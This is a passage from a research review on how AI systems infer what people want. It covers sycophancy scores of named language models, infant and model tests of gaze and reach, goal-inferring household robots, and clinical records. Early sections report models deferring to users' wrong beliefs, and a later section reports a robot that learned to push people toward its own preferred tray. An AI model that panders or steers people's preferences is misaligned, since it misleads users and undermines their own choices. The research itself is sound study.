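Yang and colleagues found that models give up their answers at high rates after pretraining, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep theirs. Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate arguments, some with citations, and had another model grade the free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of fixed options. A base model may resist a plain "Are you sure?" but still continue a detailed argument toward its conclusion.

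### Rates in named models

Assistants can also defer by softening their language without changing their answer. Botas and colleagues measure this with 349 factual claims and about 11,000 prompts in which the user appears to believe or doubt a claim. Other language models estimate how probable the user's message and the assistant's reply make the claim sound. For each claim, the researchers fit a line:

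logit(reply) = α + b × logit(user)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. If an assistant would make a claim sound 50 percent likely to a neutral user, a score of 28 means it would make the claim sound 65 percent likely to a user who seems 90 percent sure of it. With a score of 70, the claim would sound 82 percent likely to that user.

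These are the scores from August 2026 for six of the companies' main models:

| Model | In conversation | When carrying out instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher under instructions, even though the researchers kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered, chose claims on which users were unlikely to have private knowledge, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Changing the judge model barely affected the ranking but did change the size of the scores. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never changed its position would also score zero.

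Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion that conflicted with their first answer, using wrong suggestions for half of the questions and correct ones for the rest. Claude Opus 5 resisted mistakes partly by resisting suggestions in general. It adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes it look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27 percent, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

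More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) looked at questions on which models had first been uncertain. With reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1 percent of these answers to match a user's wrong belief, and Doubao changed 39.8 percent. The rate was higher with reasoning than without for all three models in the study.

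### Remedies

Telling a model not to defer to the user is the easiest remedy. Shapira and colleagues tried this, and in open models they also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to sycophancy. Both reduced agreement with the user but also made models less willing to accept information from trustworthy sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones). Deleting a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy had a similar side effect, which suggests that the two behaviors share some mechanisms. A remedy therefore needs testing on justified corrections as well as on mistakes.

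Other methods change the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's summary of an answer into two parts and lets only one of them determine the reward. The other part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length or flattery, and an adversary removes anything from it that predicts people's choices. The researchers report that their reward models were more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery. The split could still fail in principle, because if people choose flattering answers more often, flattery predicts their choices, and nothing in the data alone would lead the method to put it in the irrelevant part.

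Moya and colleagues instead add examples that break the link. They create ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a misleading feature, and let each answer win half the time. To counter sycophancy, a designer could pair a correct answer with a copy that adds "Great point!" The strength of a tie's effect in training is proportional to

tanh(|m| / 2)

where m is the difference between the rewards the model currently assigns to the two answers. If m is 0, the tie teaches the model nothing. If m is 0.2, the factor is 0.10, and if m is 2, it is 0.76. Choosing the ties with the largest differences reduced reliance on misleading features about as much as a random selection did, with fewer ties.

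To use ties, designers must know which feature is misleading, as they must with the bridging examples that Xing and colleagues recorded for robots. Designers must also decide when two answers are equally good. For example, two recipes that differ only in whether they include fish are not a tie if the user has just said they hate fish.

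## Tests of whether infants and models read gaze and reach correctly

When a person smiles at a mug, an observer can conclude that this person likes the mug, or that the mug is good and anybody would like it. A robot that serves only this person could act on either conclusion, but it should offer the mug to someone else only if the second conclusion is correct. Psychologists have tested whether infants make this distinction, and computer scientists have built similar tests for machines.

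### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave 14- and 18-month-olds a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Ninety-three percent of the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter tasted both foods, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other. In the matched condition she liked the crackers, as most of the children did, and in the mismatched condition she liked the broccoli. She then held out her hand exactly midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

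Since the hand didn't indicate either bowl, the children had to rely on what they had seen earlier. Children who assumed that everyone likes crackers would be right only in the matched condition, while those who wanted to keep the crackers would be right only in the mismatched one.

| Age | Gave the food she liked, matched | Gave the food she liked, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% of 18 children | 13% of 8 children |
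| 18 months | 76% of 29 children | 69% of 26 children |

The older children mostly gave the experimenter what she had liked, even when they disliked it themselves. They had probably acquired this ability recently, because in the mismatched condition 11 of the 12 oldest children in this group chose correctly, compared with 7 of the 14 younger ones, the result expected from guessing.

The result for the 14-month-olds is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because 68 percent of them never offered any food. Only eight responded in the mismatched condition, and seven of those gave crackers. Among the 18-month-olds, 30 percent didn't respond, with no significant difference between the conditions.

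An 18-month-old could also pass by remembering which food had made the experimenter smile and offering it to see the smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, because the children found the disgusted face at least as interesting as the smile and often laughed at it. They suggest instead that children come to treat conflicts between their own wishes and other people's as evidence that tastes differ. *The Child as Econometrician* develops this idea into a statistical model of how children infer preferences.

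### One person's taste or everyone's

The experimenter who liked the broccoli also asked for the food, so a child who concluded "she likes broccoli" would give her the same food as a child who concluded "broccoli is good". The children's own preferences hardly changed after they watched her, which counts against the second conclusion, but a clearer test requires a different person to ask for the food.

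Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, examined whether 18-month-olds expect other people to share one adult's attitude toward an object. The adult expressed emotions toward objects, either while addressing the infant with ostensive signals (cues such as eye contact that show a message is meant for someone) or without these signals. Infants who received the signals generalized the attitude to other people, as if they had learned something about the object, while the other infants treated the attitude as that adult's own taste.

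The same expression toward the same object can support different conclusions. If someone grimaces at a glass while alone at the counter, a kitchen robot might infer that the person doesn't want it. If they turn to the robot first, they may be warning it that the glass is dirty. A model given only the person's expression and the glass can't distinguish the two cases.

Parents' reports suggest that children may not show this understanding in daily life until later. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) combined reports on 1,047 children and estimated that by 28 or 29 months, half of children understand that other people can have different desires. That is about ten months later than in the food test. Parents were judging a more general understanding than the choice between two bowls requires, so the later age isn't a failed replication. Their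 answers also depended on what they had noticed at home.

### What looking times show

Younger infants can't hand over food on request, so researchers often measure how long they look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at something unexpected. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes a test by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, in which infants aged 5 and 9 months repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place as before, for the other toy, than when it reached to the new place for the same toy.

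The infants seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than to the same place. The effect was weaker at five months, and it disappeared when a grasping device replaced the hand.

Looking times are harder to interpret than actions such as handing an experimenter a piece of broccoli. Researchers have used looking times to argue that infants understand false beliefs, such as a person's mistaken belief about where a toy is. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) report in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that independent attempts to repeat those results have mostly failed. One attempt reproduced the original pattern of looking, but with a toy crane in place of the person. Adults who watched the crane didn't attribute beliefs to it, so the pattern may not show that infants attribute beliefs to people.

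They also note that one researcher and her former students produced 11 of the 15 publications that used this method to study false beliefs. These problems concern beliefs rather than preferences, so they don't overturn Woodward's result, but they are a reason to look for independent replications and other kinds of evidence before relying on a looking-time study.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

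*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts several infant experiments for machines. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid. In the test based on Woodward's study, the grid contains two objects, and a shape approaches the same one in eight trials. That object stays in roughly the same place, so the trials don't show whether the shape is pursuing the object or the place. The objects then switch positions, and the model receives two possible endings.

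A model passes if its largest prediction error is smaller for the ending in which the shape goes to the same object in its new place. Guessing would be right half the time. Gandhi and colleagues tested three models that they had trained on four-fifths of a separate set of 28,000 episodes, with the rest held back for validation. Two models used behavioral cloning to predict the shape's next action, and the third predicted the next video frame. The video model and one of the cloning models used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

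| What the model should expect | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, recurrent network | Video prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape goes to the same object, not the same place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A preference belongs to one shape, not to a newcomer | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| The shape goes to the other object only if its favorite is blocked | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| The shape takes a shorter path once an obstacle is gone | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
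| The shape fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The simple cloning model did worse than guessing on the first test because it had learned to predict that the shape would be in the same place. The two recurrent models usually predicted that the shape would go to the closer object, regardless of which object the shape had chosen before.

The high scores for shorter paths are less impressive than they look, because a model can get them by expecting every shape to move efficiently. The two recurrent models expected this even of shapes that had previously taken pointless detours, whereas infants in an earlier study formed no such expectation about an inefficient agent.

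These were small models from 2021, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do. The comparison with infants was also indirect at the time, because the infant results came from separate experiments, many of which used live actors or richer animations. Gandhi and colleagues left testing infants on the benchmark to future work.

### Eyes and heads

The benchmark's shapes have no eyes, but a robot in a kitchen can often see where a person is looking before they reach. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that process images and text can use this cue. They took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two to four objects. The models had to pick the object's name from a list.

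The researchers varied the direction of the man's head separately from his gaze. In the natural condition, he held his head however he liked. In the congruent condition, he faced the object he was looking at. In the incongruent condition, he kept his head still and looked at the other objects one by one, so only his eyes differed between photographs. Each model received every photograph with 16 versions of the question, for 21,760 trials.

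In preliminary tests with 900 similar photographs, 59 people answered 89 percent of their questions correctly, while guessing would have given about 42 percent. Of 111 vision-language models, 94 did not do significantly better than chance. The table gives accuracy in the natural condition of the main study, except for the human scores. Those come from the preliminary photographs, which were about equally difficult.

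| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE, a specialized gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2, using its gaze function | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 64% | 43% | 29% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

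The models relied on the head more than the eyes. All of them did worse when the head and eyes pointed in different directions. GPT-5.2 was right in 28 percent of those trials, compared with 45 percent when the head and eyes pointed the same way. When only the eyes changed within a set of photographs, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer for the whole set 58 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance.

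In incongruent photographs with three or four objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object the man faced over the one he was looking at 62 percent of the time when the objects were far apart and 52 percent when they were close together. These percentages exclude trials in which it chose neither. GPT-4o and InternLM didn't favor the faced object, and their answers shifted somewhat with the direction of his eyes.

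Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Larger images didn't help GPT-5.2, and people had done well with images of the original size. Listing the objects from left to right raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Instructions to look at the eyes and trace the line of sight made a significant difference only for InternLM, of 0.8 points.

But reliance on the head explains only part of the gap. A model that ignored the eyes but judged the head perfectly would score 100 percent in the congruent condition and 0 percent in the incongruent condition. GPT-5.2 was wrong in more than half of the congruent trials, so it was poor at judging head direction too. The researchers didn't test people on the incongruent photographs, so we don't know how much better people would do on them. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, dates from December 2025, so later models may do better.

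### Whether the training data are to blame

People usually turn their heads toward what they look at, so a model can often find the right object from head direction alone. GazeLLE and Moondream2 had matched human performance on GazeFollow, a collection of ordinary internet photographs. Their much lower scores here suggest that GazeFollow contains too few sidelong glances to reveal that models use this shortcut.

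Zhang and colleagues think the models' training data have the same weakness, and that this matters more than architecture. To test this, they continued training GazeLLE on 70 percent of their own photographs, including those from the preliminary tests. They set aside 20 percent for testing and used the rest to monitor training. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Test photographs | Before | After |
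|---|---|---|
| Preliminary set | 63.8% | 85.8% |
| Natural | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Congruent | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| Incongruent | 15.7% | 34.2% |

Accuracy on the incongruent photographs more than doubled, from below chance to above it. Examples that broke the usual pattern made the shortcut less useful, as they did for the robots that Xing and colleagues trained on extra camera angles.

But the experiment doesn't rule out architecture as a cause. GazeLLE is a specialized vision model, not a vision-language model, and the researchers didn't train different architectures on the same photographs. After training, GazeLLE was correct on about 98 percent of the training photographs but failed on about two thirds of the incongruent test photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small. The same three people appeared throughout the photographs, so the improvement might not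 fully carry over to new faces.

### Guessing where a reach will end

Once a person starts to reach, the arm's movement provides more evidence. For *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) recorded two people picking up objects from a table of 18. They blurred the actors' faces to hide their gaze, paused each video partway through and asked viewers which object the actor was reaching for. In some videos, the actor had to reach over or around a transparent barrier.

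The first experiment used both videos and animated stick figures. The second used only stick figures, and the researchers moved the objects to match where each actor's wrist had ended up. Random guessing would have been right about 6 percent of the time. Viewers did better than that after seeing 45 percent of the animation if the actor started standing, and 65 percent if the actor started seated and had to walk to some of the objects.

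The researchers then compared four ways to predict the viewers' guesses. The simplest favors the object closest to the actor's wrist. Two others extend the wrist's path, either in a straight line or along a curve. The fourth reasons backward from the movement to the goal using Bayes' rule:

P(object | movement, scene) ∝ P(object | scene) × P(movement | object, scene)

For each object, this model simulates how a body with the actor's proportions could reach it with little effort while keeping its balance and avoiding obstacles. The model assigns an object a higher probability of being the target the more closely the actor's real movement matches the simulated reach.

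Suppose a mug stands behind a juice carton, a glass stands in front of the carton, and a person is equally likely to want the mug or the glass. If people raise their hand high in 80 percent of reaches for the mug and 10 percent of reaches for the glass, a person who raises their hand high wants the mug with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. Extending the hand's upward path might not lead to either object.

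The body model predicted viewers' guesses slightly better than the simpler rules did, mainly early in a reach and when there was a barrier. For one object behind the barrier, the body model identified the target as soon as the arm began to lift, while the curve pointed to that object only after the hand had passed over the barrier. Later in a reach, the simpler rules worked about as well or better. Qian and colleagues suggest that viewers may simulate the body only when an easier method doesn't work well enough.

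Each model was scored on how well it matched the viewers' judgments, including the wrong ones. A good match is therefore evidence about how people interpret a reach, but it doesn't prove that a robot using the model would choose the right object more often. The body model was also simplified. For example, its torso moved on a platform instead of walking. A more realistic body model might have a larger advantage.

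### Why a person looks or reaches

The man in the gaze photographs looked at each object because the researchers had told him to, and the actors in the reaching videos were also assigned their objects. A model could answer every question in both tests correctly without learning anything about what these people liked or needed. In a kitchen, someone might look at a mug because they want it or because they have just noticed a crack in it.

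A facial expression can help distinguish identifying the option a person indicates from understanding what they mean by indicating it. In *Young children's developing ability to integrate gestural and emotional cues*, Kachel, Hardecker and Bohn (2021) had 180 children aged 22 to 46 months search for a toy. The children saw a pointing gesture or a glance toward one of the options, together with a positive or negative expression. They had to choose that option if the expression was positive and avoid it if negative. A child or model that identified the indicated option perfectly but always chose it would fail whenever the expression was negative.

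Repeated choices provide another kind of evidence, so the Baby Intuitions Benchmark shows eight of them. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that it doesn't test reasoning about what an agent perceives or believes. If someone always reaches for the same cracked mug, a model may correctly predict the next reach and infer that they prefer that mug, but it would still have to determine whether they had seen the crack.

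## Studies of robots that help by watching people

A helper has to act on its guess about what a person intends while the person is still busy, and even a mediocre guess can be worth acting on. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with 196 people recruited online. Each participant worked alongside a robot on a screen, clicking on a task to send a cartoon figure to it. A round had five or six tasks, some of which either partner could do alone and some of which needed both at once. The participant and the robot couldn't talk to each other.

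Every participant worked with three robots over 45 rounds. The fixed robot made one plan and changed it only when the person's choices made it unworkable. The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot planned around the task the person was heading for. It received the person's actual choice for half of the participants and inferred the choice from the figure's path for the other half. The inference used the noisy-rationality formula, with steps toward a task counting as better actions for someone who had chosen that task.

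The inferring robot inferred the wrong task 27 percent of the time on average, and 41 percent in the hardest layout. Its rounds were still 0.47 seconds shorter than the reactive robot's. The reactive robot's rounds were 0.52 seconds shorter than the fixed robot's. A robot given the true choice saved 0.69 seconds over the reactive robot. Participants preferred the inferring robot to the reactive one and rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale.

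Wrong guesses did little harm in this game. Every task had to be done eventually, so a robot that guessed wrong usually still did something useful, and it could revise its guess at every step. In a kitchen, a robot isn't given a list of tasks, and a wrong guess can leave an unwanted mug on the counter. The experiment is also weak evidence about reading real movement, because the software drew the figure's curved path. In a real room, a robot would have to cope with errors in detecting where a person is looking as well.

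### Inferring the goal or predicting the next action

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, describe two designs for robots that help without instructions. The first infers the person's goal and plans toward it. If someone fills the kettle, the robot works out that they want tea and fetches a mug. Its designers have to supply a list of possible goals and records of past actions, each labeled with the goal behind it. The robot can help only with a task already under way, and by the time it can tell which goal is likely, there may be little left to do. Robots of this kind also tend to ignore habits, so they can't predict that someone will want coffee at eight o'clock or take cream in it.

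The other design predicts what the person will do next and does it for them. It needs only a log of what people in the household did and when. If someone always takes out a mug at eight, the robot takes it out for them. The robot can also prepare hours ahead. But like behavioral cloning, this design doesn't represent what the mug is for, and the robot's mistakes can create situations the log doesn't cover.

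Researchers usually test such robots by replaying a log and counting how many of the robot's actions match it, but the person in the log can't react when the robot misplaces a mug. Patel and Chernova therefore built a simulation of three households in which the person could respond. In one version, a language model decided whether the simulated person would accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. In another, a scripted person followed the routine and retrieved objects from wherever the robot had left them.

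Two existing action predictors, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 on replayed logs, but 0.22 and 0.002 with the responsive person. The table shows the effect on the simulated people, as a percentage of the actions they would have taken alone. Net savings are the actions the robot spared them, minus the extra actions they took to undo its work. Disturbed actions are those that became harder because an object was in the wrong place.

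| Helper | Net savings, responsive person | Disturbed, responsive person | Net savings, scripted person | Disturbed, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Perfect foresight | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

For every 10 actions the responsive person would have taken alone, STREAK added 16. GAP, Patel and Chernova's own robot, combines the two designs. A language model sorts the log by goal, such as a cereal breakfast, and the robot learns how the household usually carries out each one. It then infers the current goal from what the person is doing and predicts later goals from the routine. With the responsive person, 62 percent of GAP's actions toward a current goal were right, compared with 53 percent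 of its actions toward a future goal.

GAP's advantage doesn't show that inferring goals is better than predicting actions, because no helper in the comparison relied on goal inference alone. No real people took part, and a language model may be more likely to put a bowl back than a person in a hurry.

In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used recordings of a real person eating breakfast at a desk on five days. Their robot is closer to the action-predicting design. If the person fetched milk after pouring cereal today, the robot should bring milk when they pour cereal tomorrow. It stores such rules as text, grouped by phase of the routine, because an empty bowl needs cereal before breakfast and clearing up afterward. Once a second, a vision-language model reads the rules and the latest images and proposes one of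 six tasks or none. After each day, the model reviews the video and revises the rules.

These are the results for the fifth day:

| Correct response | Share of such proposals that were right | Share of moments calling for it that the robot caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bring cereal | 93% | 69% |
| Bring milk | 84% | 69% |
| Put cereal away | 34% | 15% |
| Put milk away | 71% | 49% |
| Put bowl away | 66% | 69% |
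| Throw away used wipe | 53% | 100% |
| Do nothing | 83% | 74% |

As the robot learned the routine, it became more helpful but also more intrusive. On the first day it never correctly proposed bringing milk. When it should have done nothing, it proposed a task 10 percent of the time on the first day and 26 percent by the fifth. Some of these false alarms came when the person briefly handled an object they normally used to begin a step, but didn't continue. Lee and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the person in such cases, which their system can't yet do.

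When the person switched to a different routine, with vitamins instead of cereal, the robot predicted worse with its old rules than with no rules, but its predictions recovered after one overnight revision. In a separate test of the whole system, the robot arm completed 41 of 60 tasks. The prediction scores come from replayed video, so they have the same weakness that Patel and Chernova found in replayed logs.

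### Assistants that watch a screen

Software can infer what people want from what they do on a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that turns screenshots into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence, and acts on them. For example, it can infer from messages to a friend that the user is getting ready for a wedding. But screen activity is messy evidence, because real use mixes several unfinished tasks with aimless browsing. *PIRA-Bench* (2026), a test for such assistants, deliberately reproduces this mix.

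An assistant of this kind also has to avoid making suggestions when none are needed. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) tested this on 215 situations that called for a suggestion and 100 that didn't. An assistant called HIM-Agent made a suggestion in 71 of the 100 situations that didn't call for one. ExpActivator, the paper's own method, did so in 36 using the same underlying model, but it missed about 20 percent of the situations that called for a suggestion, compared with 12 percent for HIM-Agent.

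F1, a popular summary score, obscures this difference. It combines the share of a program's suggestions that were due with the share of due suggestions that it made. HIM-Agent scored 79.6 and ExpActivator scored 81.0. A program that always made a suggestion would score 81.1, because help was due in about two thirds of the situations.

How often people do something is a poor guide to what they want from such an assistant. Someone who opens a tax program every evening in April, for example, probably doesn't enjoy using it. *Deep Personalization* (2026) instructs the model behind its desktop assistant not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference.

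### When help changes the evidence

If a robot brings the milk every morning, the person stops fetching it. A log of the person's actions then contains no sign that they want milk, so the robot also has to record its own deliveries and their outcomes.

Keeping only the successful deliveries doesn't solve the problem. Patel and Chernova trained only on the person's actions and the robot actions that the person had accepted. With the scripted person, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbed actions rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that the filtered log left out the results of the robot's mistakes, so it no longer resembled the home the robot worked in. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because people, like operators who don't take over from a robot, may leave its work alone either because they like it or because changing it is too much trouble.

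People also change how they respond. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share simulated roads with a car that tried to slow them down. The car used a model to predict how a driver would react, for instance by yielding when the car cut in front. Forty-five online participants chose between yielding and passing, and another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times in total, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

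By the end, the online participants passed the car more often on the highway and at the intersection. They had rarely yielded at the roundabout from the start. The 10 drivers also got farther along the road in all three settings. They had practiced without the car until they reached expert scores, so better steering probably doesn't explain the change. A robot that learned from its first few meetings that people yield would have been wrong more and more often. People in the kitchen might also change their behavior if they discovered that touching the kettle made the robot bring a mug. Some might touch it to summon the robot, and others might avoid it.

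### When counting choices picks the wrong favorite

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help people who, as often happens, have to choose before they know what they like. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards they have to discover. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, the robot sees the request and decides which option to deliver, and the person experiences a reward that the robot never sees.

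If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally requests the wrong thing, the robot can deliver whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss under this rule stays finite however long the interaction continues. They also prove that the rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like.

Suppose tea always gives a person 0.4 points of enjoyment, and they know this. A new juice gives 1 point on 80 percent of days and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.8. The person tries the juice first and then normally asks for whichever drink has the better average so far. The robot serves the drink the person has requested most often, or the one requested most recently if there is a tie.

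| Day | Request | Total requests (juice, tea) | Robot serves | Enjoyment | Juice's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Juice | 1, 0 | Juice | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Tea | 1, 1 | Tea | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Tea | 1, 2 | Tea | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Tea | 1, 3 | Tea | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Juice, out of curiosity | 2, 3 | Tea | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | Tea | 2, 4 | Tea | 0.4 | 0 |

The first glass of juice is bad, which happens one time in five. From the second day on, the person and the robot settle on tea, so the person learns nothing more about juice. The proof assumes a person who is never curious and would therefore have kept choosing tea even without a robot.

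On the fifth day, the robot's help can leave the person worse off. Alone, they would have drunk the juice and probably enjoyed it. Enjoying it would have raised juice's average to 0.5, above tea's, and they would have asked for juice again. The robot instead serves tea, because the person has asked for tea three times and juice twice. Each further request for tea seems to confirm that they prefer it, but all of these requests result from the same bad glass of juice.

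Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this trap if it occasionally serves each drink whether or not the person asked for it, does so less and less often, and otherwise serves the most requested drink. In the long run the pair then settles on the best drink, as long as the person asks most often for the drink with the best average so far.

They also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each round paid 1 point or nothing. The table shows how the robots changed the total reward.

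| How the simulated person chose | Robot trained for this way of choosing | Robot trained for people who already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a reward, switch after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could plausibly be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
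| Nearly the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Someone who repeats a choice after a reward and switches after none learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each request reveals whether the last option gave a reward. With the right robot, this person did almost as well as the best unassisted learner. But a robot trained for that person lowered the reward of someone who usually chose the option with the best average reward. Designers would need to know how real people learn, which these simulations can't show.

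In another version, the robot could act first or let the person choose. A robot trained to help someone still learning what they liked first tried out the options for them, then watched what they chose, and then took over and picked the option they seemed to prefer. A robot trained to help someone who already knew what they liked skipped the first step.

### Acting so that people reveal their goals

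A robot can also arrange shared work so that the person's next action is more informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. They score each situation by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

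M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if they have goal i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee. While the kettle is empty, they would fill it in both cases, so M is 0. Once the water has boiled, they would reach for either the tea or the coffee, so M is 1 if D runs from 0 to 1. A robot that fills and boils the kettle helps with either drink, and the person sooner makes the choice that shows which one they want.

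Ghose and colleagues tested this with simulated people who took turns with a robot to prepare one of 30 meals. The robot knew the list of meals but not which one the person had in mind. It looked several moves ahead for actions that would suit many recipes and make the person's later actions more revealing. An average meal took 18.7 steps, and the pair needed 0.70 extra. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible while following its current best guess needed 7.02 extra steps, partly because it fetched specific ingredients, such as an onion, too early. An earlier version that ignored past actions needed 9.46 extra steps, and a robot that updated its guess without trying to make the person's actions more revealing needed 11.0.

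There is much less evidence from a real robot. It was tested on only two meals, with one of the researchers as the partner. The meals took 1 and 3 extra steps, compared with 7 to 10 for the other methods. The partner presumably knew what the robot was supposed to find out, a problem that Pfungst controlled for with Hans.

There are good reasons for this kind of probing. Pancakes and muffins begin with the same steps, so a robot that only watches may learn which one a person is making too late to help. Questions can interrupt people, and a request such as "oatmeal" leaves the toppings and many other details unspecified. When people are still learning what they like, watching alone may never reveal the best option, as in the juice example.

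A robot can change the preference it is trying to measure. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues simulated people who steered a robot arm toward one of three trays, only one of which had enough room. The robot blended its own commands with the person's. Its designers rewarded it for completing the task with little intervention, not for changing what the person wanted. But it had a model of how the person's goals responded to experience, and it learned to push harder at the start so that the person came to want the tray it favored. It changed people's preferred path to a cup in the same way.

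Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot knew best, so it was right about the tray. A robot that was wrong would have the same incentive to push people toward its choice, and that choice would then look correct in the records. The same thing happens when people take whichever object a robot slides toward them.

Tian and colleagues also showed that a robot can influence how real people learn, though the robot was teaching them a skill. Ten participants steered a real robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot exaggerated the drift at first, their commands were closer to ideal than when they learned without its help. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the study didn't test whether the robot could change what they wanted.

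Boiling a kettle interferes less than pushing someone's hand toward a tray, but it can still influence what they choose. A person who hadn't decided between tea and juice may choose tea because the water is hot. Ghose and colleagues assume that the person keeps one goal throughout, so their scores couldn't reveal such a change of mind. The bandit model includes a similar assumption, because each option's average reward is fixed and tasting the juice teaches the person about that reward without changing it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) allows for preferences that change as someone uses an assistant, but it trains its assistant on simulated users.

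Researchers could measure the effect directly in an experiment with real people by boiling the kettle in advance for a random half of them and comparing what the two groups choose. If more people chose tea when the water was already hot, the robot's preparation would be influencing the choice as well as revealing it.

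## Hospital models that learn from what clinicians do

Household robots have learned from a few days of breakfasts or from simulated homes. Hospitals record human actions on a far larger scale, along with the time of each order and, later, what happened to the patient. When a doctor orders a blood test at four in the morning, prescribes antibiotics, or draws an ink line beside a mole during a skin exam, the action also suggests what the doctor suspects.

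The doctor, like the emergency doctors in the expertise test, may be responding to something that is not in the record, such as the way a patient is breathing. A model that sees the order can therefore predict illness from the doctor's reaction to it. Hospitals are good places to study this because the outcome often shows whether the doctor's suspicion was right, and because hundreds of hospitals already use such models.

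### The timing of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of a laboratory test predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive about three years later. For each of 272 kinds of test, they picked one test per patient at random. Some of their models used the test's result, while others used its hour, its day of the week and any earlier test of the same kind. All the models also used the patient's age, sex and race.

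Of the 174 kinds of test in the comparison, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118. The white blood cell count, which can indicate infection, shows why:

| Result and timing | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low, 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
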